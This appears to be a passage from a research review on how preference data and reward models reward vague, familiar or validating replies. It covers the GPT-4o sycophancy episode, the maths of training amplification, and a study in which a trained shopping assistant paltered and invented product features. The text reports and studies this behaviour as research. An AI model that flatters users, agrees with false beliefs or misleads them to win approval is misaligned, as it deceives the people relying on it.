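This correction may work less well on vague replies from other sources. GPT-4o wrote the vague replies for both training and testing, following the same instruction, so the reward models may have learned to recognise one style of vagueness. The new pairs also made an already rejected reply worse, so they could not teach a reward model how to judge a vaguer reply that is otherwise better, for example because the specific reply contains an error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can redirect training towards others, because reward models rely on several correlated features.

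### When concrete detail misleads

Some LLM judges have the opposite fault. Park and colleagues describe a "concreteness bias", a tendency to favor replies with specific details such as figures, citations and technical terms, even when those replies are wrong. They wrote or collected 80 test cases, each pairing a correct reply with an attractive but incorrect one, and showed each judge every pair in both orders. Fourteen of the cases tested concreteness.

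GPT-4o chose correctly in 92.9% of the concreteness comparisons, the older GPT-3.5 in 60.7%, and PandaLM, a model trained as a judge, in 14.3%. PandaLM did badly across the whole test and got every comparison about length wrong, so its score doesn't show a particular problem with concreteness. Two of the four existing reward models that Park and colleagues tested made no mistakes on concreteness.

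These results come from a few hand-picked cases and models from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger models already did well. Researchers still check for the problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on a benchmark covering seven superficial qualities, including concreteness, length, assertiveness and sycophancy.

Judging replies by how thorough they look could explain both a bias towards concrete detail and a tolerance of vagueness, though the two seem contradictory. GPT-4o was instructed to make its vague replies sound comprehensive, and a long list of topics can look as thorough as an exact figure. A judge that does not check the content could be misled by either. If so, rewarding detail would be a poor way to reduce vagueness, because a model could get the reward by inventing a percentage.

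The 2024 paper *Human feedback is not gold standard* reports that the assertiveness of a reply skews how many factual errors annotators perceive in it. This supports Bjarnason's claim that tone influences raters, but not his assumption that it leads them to prefer vague replies. A specific reply such as "Take 400 milligrams" is at least as assertive as a vague one such as "many people find that medication helps".

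### Do raters prefer familiar wording?

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why chatbots give repetitive answers. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. They trace part of the problem to typicality bias, annotators' tendency to favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful.

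To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues treated the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the reply really is, and ε is noise. The middle term measures how familiar the reply is, using the probability π_ref given to it by a base model, which is trained only to predict text. If α is above zero, raters reward familiar wording even when replies are equally useful.

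They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the reply that was more probable under a base model got the higher helpfulness rating. They found an α of 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

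These figures imply a moderate effect. In the Llama estimate, one standard deviation of familiarity corresponds to a difference of about 0.62 in average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), so a typical token in the more familiar reply is about 1.85 times as probable as one in the other. By the formula for paired choices, 1 / (1 + exp(−0.57 × 0.62)), the more familiar reply would get the higher rating about 59% of the time.

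The estimate is stronger evidence about raters than the Skywork results, because it comes from human ratings. But one of two equally correct replies may be clearer, more complete or better organised, and these qualities could also make it more probable. Some of the estimated bias towards familiar wording may therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. This comparison does not control for correctness, and GPT-4, rather than people, labelled one of the datasets.

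Familiar wording can still be specific rather than vague or generic. The joke about the mugged coffee is familiar, but it is specifically about coffee and wouldn't suit someone who wanted a joke about tea. Barnum statements are usually stock phrases, so typicality bias could favour them, but it would equally favour the standard correct explanation of photosynthesis.

### Does training give models a taste for predictable writing?

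If preference data rewards familiar text, a model trained on it might prefer familiar text when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They followed each family from its base model through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimisation. The model from each stage wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

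Training made the writing more predictable. Measured with the other family's base model, stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those by their base model, and stories by the trained Zephyr models were about 24% to 25% less surprising. But almost all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any preferences, so by this measure annotators' choices between replies can't be the main reason these models write predictably. Measured with each family's own fully trained model, the stories did become still more predictable after preference training, so that stage may have reinforced a style particular to the family.

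*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on examples can make a model's output either less or more varied, depending on the model and the data.

Training barely changed how the models judged stories. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked them which of two stories was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story was as much as one percentage point higher than its base model's. These estimates are quite uncertain because they come from ten prompts. The researchers calculated that the true increase could be as large as 2.7 points for an average pair of stories and about 5 points for pairs that differed widely in predictability.

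This counts against assuming that a bias in the ratings must reappear in the judgements of every model trained on them. It doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' estimate, which concerns people. The judges were also small models reading fiction, and a larger model comparing answers to practical questions might behave differently. Training did introduce other faults in the judges. When asked which story was "more creative", one of the Zephyr judges chose a version with the words in scrambled order over the original story 87% of the time.

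Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and could not do so reliably. When they made Zephyr's word choices more random, one story had a map that showed a river, followed by a statement that the river had not existed for centuries and a question about how it could be missing from the map. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Their reasons seem sound, since three of the less predictable stories were logically incoherent and only one of the more predictable stories scored as badly. The same link between predictability and quality could have inflated the estimate of typicality bias.

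### Empty statements that sound profound

A statement can also be vague without being familiar. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) asked several models to rate how profound sentences were, including grammatical ones with no clear meaning, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." On a scale from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"), GPT-4 gave 30 of these meaningless sentences an average of 3.70, while people in an earlier study had given them 2.56.

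As with the vague research answers, people gave the nonsense lower ratings than the model did, but the average person still credited it with some depth. Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat ratings below 3 as a sign that people found the sentences not profound, yet 2 on this scale meant "somewhat profound" and 3 meant "fairly profound".

A version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on human feedback rated nonsense statements higher than the version without such training did. It also rated mundane and motivational statements higher, so the feedback may have raised its ratings in general rather than taught it to favor empty language. GPT-4's error was not hard to correct, since including one to three example ratings in the prompt brought its ratings of the nonsense close to people's.

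### Generic replies and replies about the rater

None of these experiments measured whether a reply would suit other people equally well. Researchers could measure this by comparing the probability a base model assigns to a reply after its own question with the probability it assigns after similar questions from other users. The advice to listen to one's body would be about equally probable after any complaint of a sore joint, whereas the explanation about running downhill would be much more probable after the runner's question. They could then repeat Zhang and colleagues' analysis to see whether raters prefer generic replies to specific ones that are equally correct.

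The ratings might contain little information either way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that greetings and routine factual exchanges often don't engage any real preference, and that annotators rate them only because the task requires it. Such ratings would add noise to the preference data without favouring generic replies, but they would make a reward model depend more on any small bias in the remaining ratings of similar exchanges.

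Bharadwaj and colleagues' human judges rejected vague answers on a subject they knew well. An expert who reads that researchers "employ an array of datasets" can tell that the names of the datasets are missing. A user who reads "you are harder on yourself than other people realise" doesn't notice that anything is missing, because they fill in the details from their own memories. The same person might therefore reject a vague answer about clarifying questions but prefer a vague description of their own character to a specific one, much as Harris and Greene's students did.

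## Does preference data reward replies that validate the rater?

A reply can validate raters only if it is addressed to them, and much preference data comes from people judging replies to somebody else or pretending to be the user. For Anthropic's helpfulness data, part of the HH-RLHF collection, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*).

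In other collections, the rater is the person the reply addresses. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, visitors type a message, see replies from two models and vote for one. For PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, participants talked with several models and rated the replies to their own messages. ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are also rating replies to their own messages, and OpenAI noted in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT "for deeply personal advice". But many of these ratings don't concern anything personal. In a PRISM example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), someone asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma.

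Crowdworkers and users could both teach a model to validate people, but only those judging a reply about themselves can be showing subjective validation.

### Replies that match the user's beliefs

Later researchers often trace the idea that ratings teach sycophancy to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices:

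P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's weight. This is the usual formula for paired choices, with the difference in score split into named parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

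Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features of which reply crowdworkers preferred, though not always the top one. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

The feature covers much more than flattery. It also applies when a user asks for a vegetarian recipe and gets one, or when a reply agrees with a belief that is correct. The formula partly accounts for this by weighting truthfulness separately, but it relies on GPT-4 to judge what is true.

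For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comments. They compared a reply that convincingly agreed with the user with two truthful replies, a bare correction and a correction that explained the mistake. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

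Those percentages describe a reward model. Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers the agreeing reply beside the explained correction, with five people judging each pair. People usually chose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers give the human rates only in a chart and call the preference for agreeing replies "non-negligible". Each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, which gave it a good chance of being chosen.

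The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. Their mistakes show that a persuasive falsehood can fool an outsider. This is a problem for training, but it is different from raters liking to be told they are right. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people and reward models favoured sycophantic replies at similar rates, but their finding has the same limit because their judges were also crowdworkers.

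### Is the agreement deserved?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the search on a larger scale and tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a collection in which annotators from five countries chose among four replies. When a user made a claim, a language model judged whether it was valid and rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 replies that three of the researchers also judged, the model matched their majority verdict 92% of the time.

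| Collection | Preferred reply more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Wins for the more validating reply, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters tended to prefer the more validating reply, but much of this preference was reasonable because the users were right. When a user's factual claim was valid, the more validating reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

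When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, raters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less validating reply by 2.3. As the stakes rose, the preference for validation grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. This pattern is consistent with people liking to hear that they were right in their own quarrels and caring less about other people's. But the collections also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the replies, and Chatbot Arena users may invent quarrels to test the models.

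The category closest to a Barnum statement is an unsupported claim that users make about their own character. Only Community Alignment had more than 100 comparisons involving such claims, and its annotators preferred the less validating reply by 7.7 points. This single result is weak evidence against the idea that raters reward a model for endorsing any self-image. The other two collections had too few of these claims to analyse, so anything their raters taught a model about describing people's characters came mostly from comparisons about other things.

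### Comfort and gentle wording

Raters may also reward an emotionally supportive tone, whether or not the reply agrees with the user. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSYS. Preferred replies contained more emotional validation (reassurance and empathy without criticism) and more indirect language (hedges and suggestions instead of instructions), but they were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions.

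Raters seem to have rewarded a gentle manner more than uncritical content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a later version of this work with four datasets and call the differences significant but small. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, so not all of the preferences are human.

Indirect language could also make replies vaguer. "You might consider talking to him" is less likely to be wrong than "End it", which one human adviser told a woman whose boyfriend had been lying to her. The models that Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested used indirect language in 87% of their replies to such questions, compared with 20% for human advisers. They offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for the humans.

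Reward models may also show this preference. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and examined which words influenced their scores. They conclude that the scores depended more on "supportive framing" and safety in context than on isolated keywords. However, the four features they measured separately were length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, so they did not quantify how much warmth affected the scores.

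### Advice about personal conflicts

Preference datasets record which reply people chose, but not how it affected them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured both in two experiments, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third. Altogether, 2,405 people in the United States took part.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone in a dispute, for example with a relative or a housemate. The researchers had adapted the four disputes from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read one reply, which either approved of what they had supposedly done or said they were in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated the reply.

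In the remaining experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after approval than after disapproval. The scales ran from 1 to 7, except for the two trust scales, which ran from 0 to 7.

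| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
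| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave better ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise or change. In their messages to the other person, about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. In the 2025 version, participants described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as the disapproving one. Like Forer's students, they seem to have taken agreement with their view of themselves as a sign of accuracy.

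The source and style of the reply mattered less than its verdict. Participants rated a reply higher when they believed a person had written it, but an approving reply influenced their views of the dispute just as much when they believed an AI had written it. Rewriting the replies in the tone of a close friend did not significantly change their quality ratings. This seems to conflict with the preference for a gentle manner in the datasets, although a friendly tone is not the same as emotional reassurance.

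The comparison between real and imagined conflicts also bears on paid annotators. Of the three experiments, approval raised quality ratings least in the one where participants discussed their own lives, though it should have raised them most there if it worked only on people with something at stake. The experiments differed in other ways, such as whether they used an eight-round chat or a single message, but they suggest that annotators who play the part of a user can share a user's liking for approval.

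The main weakness is that the researchers compared approval only with disapproval. They chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live chats, so some participants were presumably in the right. Those participants had good reason to mark down a chatbot that condemned them, because its advice was bad. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the disapproving reply agreed with the forum's verdict. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral reply for comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

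The participants in these experiments also did not choose between two replies, as annotators do. The approving replies considered the other person's feelings significantly less often than the critical ones did, and someone who sees one of each side by side might notice this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings affecting a product is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model had drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account on 2 May, the company added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

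The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

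Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings, choices and usage of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

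The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the company had just added to training. If those ratings favoured agreeable replies, a more agreeable model would pass. Approval from clients had similarly misled Hyman about palmistry.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction.

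The case is good evidence that users can approve of a change that the developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the change, because OpenAI altered several things at once and neither post gives figures for their separate effects.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might undermine users' judgement, for example by endorsing a belief that others were persecuting them or by writing personal messages that they seemed to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater potential to undermine their judgement. Some of that approval may be deserved, since a user who wanted help with a difficult message may have received a good one.

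Sycophancy may also come from sources other than ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present once the models had learned to imitate example answers. Human ratings could still have contributed indirectly, because developers often have existing models write those examples, and those models may have learned from ratings.

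### People who do not reward flattery

Naveed and Fain made a comparison close to the one Cheng and colleagues lacked. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or accurate above all, and with no such instructions. In one study, 200 people each talked with one of these versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard.

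Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the default for respect, satisfaction or trust. The version that put accuracy first did worse than the default on all three. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default, even though its instructions included remaining respectful.

These results suggest that people reward some agreeableness but give little further reward for extra flattery. Even the default version sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time on a test where 50% would show no lean. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small preference for flattery. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants disliked being contradicted or the way the accurate version contradicted them.

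In another experiment, praise made agreement less convincing. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed from 1 to 7:

| | Kept presenting both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
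| Complimentary tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adopting the user's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also paid compliments, and more authentic when its tone was neutral. Sun and Wang link these differences to differences in trust. Raters might therefore penalise obvious flattery but still reward agreement that looks like independent judgement, which would be harder for a developer to notice.

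The result needs to be replicated. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81 for qualities such as warmth and praise. Compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust.

Outside experiments, many users have complained about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT and quotes one user who found its praise "really annoying" and could no longer trust its evaluation. Others lost motivation when they realised that their confidence had rested on flattery. Some users defended the behaviour, a few by appealing to principles of psychotherapy. People who discuss sycophancy online have already noticed it, so their complaints are weak evidence of how users rate flattery that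 they take for a fair assessment.

### Reassurance, agreement and statements that fit anyone

Validation can be good advice. Suppose a man who nursed his mother through a long illness asks whether it is wrong to feel relieved that she has died. A reply that many carers feel this way, and that relief does not mean he loved her less, is comforting because it is true. The reply is openly general, because he wanted to know whether other people feel the same. A Barnum statement, such as "you feel things more deeply than others realise", would instead present a general claim as if it described him in particular.

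Measures of sycophancy can count deserved comfort as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, criticises the scoring method introduced by Cheng, Yu and colleagues for counting any acknowledgement of the user's feelings as validation, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. In one of its experiments, replies written to minimise that score avoided sycophancy, but most failed a separate check for appropriate validation. Some of the emotional validation that raters preferred in the datasets may also have been appropriate.

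Agreeing with a user also differs from telling them something that would fit anyone. "You were right not to invite your sister" may be sycophantic, but it applies to one family quarrel. "You clearly care about doing the right thing" would suit almost anyone who asks for advice about a conflict, including the sister. Most of the evidence on sycophancy concerns the first kind of statement, because researchers measured whether a reply took the user's side, not whether it would have suited another user.

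Emotional validation comes closer to a Barnum statement. Cheng, Yu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to stop overthinking when people don't text back. GPT-4o answered that it was "completely understandable to feel anxious" and that the user was not alone. Nearly everyone who asks that question could accept the answer, though it isn't presented as special insight into the person.

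## How far does training enlarge a small bias in the ratings?

Where raters favour validating replies, they seem to do so only slightly. A trained model could still favour them much more than its raters do, because even a small advantage in score can have a large effect during training.

### A worked example

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its starting point. Without one, a model may drift into nonsense that happens to score well. As Lambert explains, the usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the replies the model now writes. If b is the strength of the penalty, the aim of training is to maximise

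average reward − b × KL divergence

Suppose that every reply is either generic or specific, and that generic replies all score d higher than specific ones. Let p₀ be the share of generic replies before training and p the share afterwards. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise is

p·d − b [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

This is largest where its slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

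p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(d/b)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a generic reply by exp(d/b). Similarly, when there are many different replies, the best model gives each one a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/b).

Suppose that raters choose the generic reply 55% of the time when both replies are equally useful. The formula for paired choices then gives a d of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the starting model writes generic replies 20% of the time, the result depends heavily on b.

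| Penalty strength b | Odds of a generic reply multiplied by | Generic replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

With the penalty b set to about 0.126, the model would write generic replies 55% of the time, as often as raters choose them. A stronger penalty keeps the rate below 55%, because the starting model seldom wrote such replies, and a weaker one lets it rise above 55%. In this example, whether training enlarges the raters' bias depends on the penalty the developer chooses.

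Some developers also use a reward model without training the language model further. The language model writes N replies, and the developers keep the one that scores highest. If generic replies always score slightly higher than others, the chosen reply is generic whenever at least one of the N is. If 20% of the model's replies are generic, that happens 59% of the time with four replies and 97% of the time with 16. A 51% preference for generic replies would have the same effect as a 90% preference, because only the ranking of the scores matters.

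These figures assume that there are only two kinds of reply, that the reward model matches the raters' choices exactly, and that training finds the best possible solution. Developers often stop training well short of that, which would make the shift smaller. Errors in the reward model could make it larger or smaller. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, its gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other. Training can therefore amplify faults in a reward model that its raters do not share, such as the tolerance of vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

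Training also enlarges good preferences, by the same arithmetic. If raters chose the specific reply 55% of the time, training with a b of 0.1 would cut generic replies from 20% to about 3%. Training therefore favours whichever kind of reply raters prefer once all its qualities count, including usefulness, even if they have some weakness for generic ones.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general condition under which training increases a related fault, agreeing with a user's false belief. For a given question, agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(reward/b) is higher among replies that agree with the user than among replies that correct the user. The effect is small if the starting model almost always or almost never agrees, because there is little room for change.

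When the penalty is strong, comparing average rewards is enough to show which replies training will favour. With a weaker penalty, a few exceptional replies can reverse the result. In an example adapted from their appendix, generic replies always score 1, while nine in ten specific replies score 0 and the other one is excellent and scores 3. The generic replies have the higher average. Starting from 20%, training raises their share to 23% when the penalty b is 2, but lowers it to 19% when b is 1 and to 4% when b is 0.5. Training can thus favour specific replies despite their lower average, provided raters recognise the excellent ones. Exceptionally pleasing flattery could have the opposite effect.

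Counting how many pairs a kind of reply wins is not enough to predict what training will do, because the strength of each preference also matters. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias as the average log odds that they prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. Suppose raters prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The nine mild preferences add up to 1.8 and the strong rejection contributes −2.9, so a reward model that matched these preferences exactly would favour correction on average.

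Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that supported the user and 64 that gave the facts, and publicly available reward models scored them all. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of N replies made agreement more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the rest.

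This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the measured rewards predicted the direction of the change. It also means that the reward models scored truthful replies higher on most questions, which may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. But Shapira and colleagues instructed the model to agree or to correct, which probably produced more clear-cut replies than users normally see. They also did not test generic replies.

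They also suggest, but did not test, that ratings will favour agreement more when people judge replies to their own messages, since someone who holds a misconception may prefer a reply that shares it. If this is right, the effect should be stronger for replies about the rater's own character, because almost everyone already has beliefs about that.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement. In the example with generic replies, the equivalent penalty would be 0.20, exactly the advantage that the raters' bias created. The share of generic replies would stay at 20% rather than fall, because the correction does not remove a fault that the starting model already has.

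Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy. But a developer needs a reliable way to detect the fault during training, and a model could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, for example by leaving out inconvenient facts. Generic replies may be even harder to detect, because the developer has to know whether a reply would suit other people.

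### A shopping assistant trained to please

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured vague and misleading language in two small Llama models before and after preference training as assistants for online shoppers. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to truth. OpenAI's o3-mini, used as an LLM judge, checked the replies for four kinds of it. The table shows how much more common each kind became, apparently in percentage points, in the shopping task, in a test covering 100 other assistant roles, and on political questions.

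| Category | Meaning | Shopping | Other roles | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without support | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

In one case, a shopper needed a television with an OLED screen, but the assistant had no information on the screen type of two of the three models available. Before training, it told the shopper so. After training, it instead described the two in appealing but noncommittal terms, saying they "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks" and mentioning other benefits associated with OLED.

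The models also made more false or unsupported claims. When information about a feature was missing, the share of the larger Llama model's replies telling the shopper that the product had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Liang and colleagues compared these claims with the probability the model assigned to each feature being present. They found that training had mainly weakened the link between the two, so the model made less use of the right information, much of which it still had.

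A larger Llama model, not people, supplied the preferences behind these changes. *RLHS*, an earlier paper on the training by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes how the model played the shopper and chose between two services in 10,000 training comparisons. The simulated shopper could not see the products' features and had to judge the assistant before learning whether a purchase had worked out. The results show what can happen when training rewards immediate satisfaction and the rater cannot check the claims. They are weaker evidence about human raters, who might be more suspicious of a salesman.

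The categories are also hard to apply consistently. When people labelled the same replies, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LLM judge matched the majority of people in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. Readers can therefore reasonably trust the large increases in the shopping task more than the exact sizes of the small ones elsewhere.

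After training, paltering (misleading someone with true statements) harmed shoppers more than vague language did. Liang and colleagues estimated how each category affected the value of a purchase, on a scale from −1 for a product that lacked the required feature to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. Paltering lowered the value by 0.89 after training, compared with 0.49 before, while empty rhetoric and weasel words had no significant effect after training. Vague replies may do more harm when people want to learn about themselves, because they don't buy anything that could later turn out to be wrong.

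The experiment does not establish that training enlarged the simulated shopper's bias, because Liang and colleagues did not report how often the shopper preferred empty rhetoric when the two services were otherwise equally good. If it did so nearly every time, the trained model only reproduced that bias.

### Loss of variety

A model may also become more generic because its replies become more alike. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse". If 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% another, a model trained on an exact reward model without a penalty will always give the first. The penalty prevents this, but it also preserves the starting model's tendencies. In the example above, for instance, a b of 1 gave 23% generic replies, although raters chose them 55% of the time.

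Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, designed so that the model gives each reply as often as the raters' preferences imply. They tested a version of this on two small models that are now several generations old. On a measure where zero means a perfect match with the reward model's preferences, Llama-2-7B scored 2.23 after standard training and 1.57 with the new method, while OPT-1.3B scored 1.16 and 0.68.

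Matching the raters' preferences doesn't always improve a model. Given one generic and one specific reply, the method would produce the generic one 55% of the time, compared with 20% for the starting model. It prevents training from exaggerating the raters' preferences, but it still reproduces the mistaken ones.

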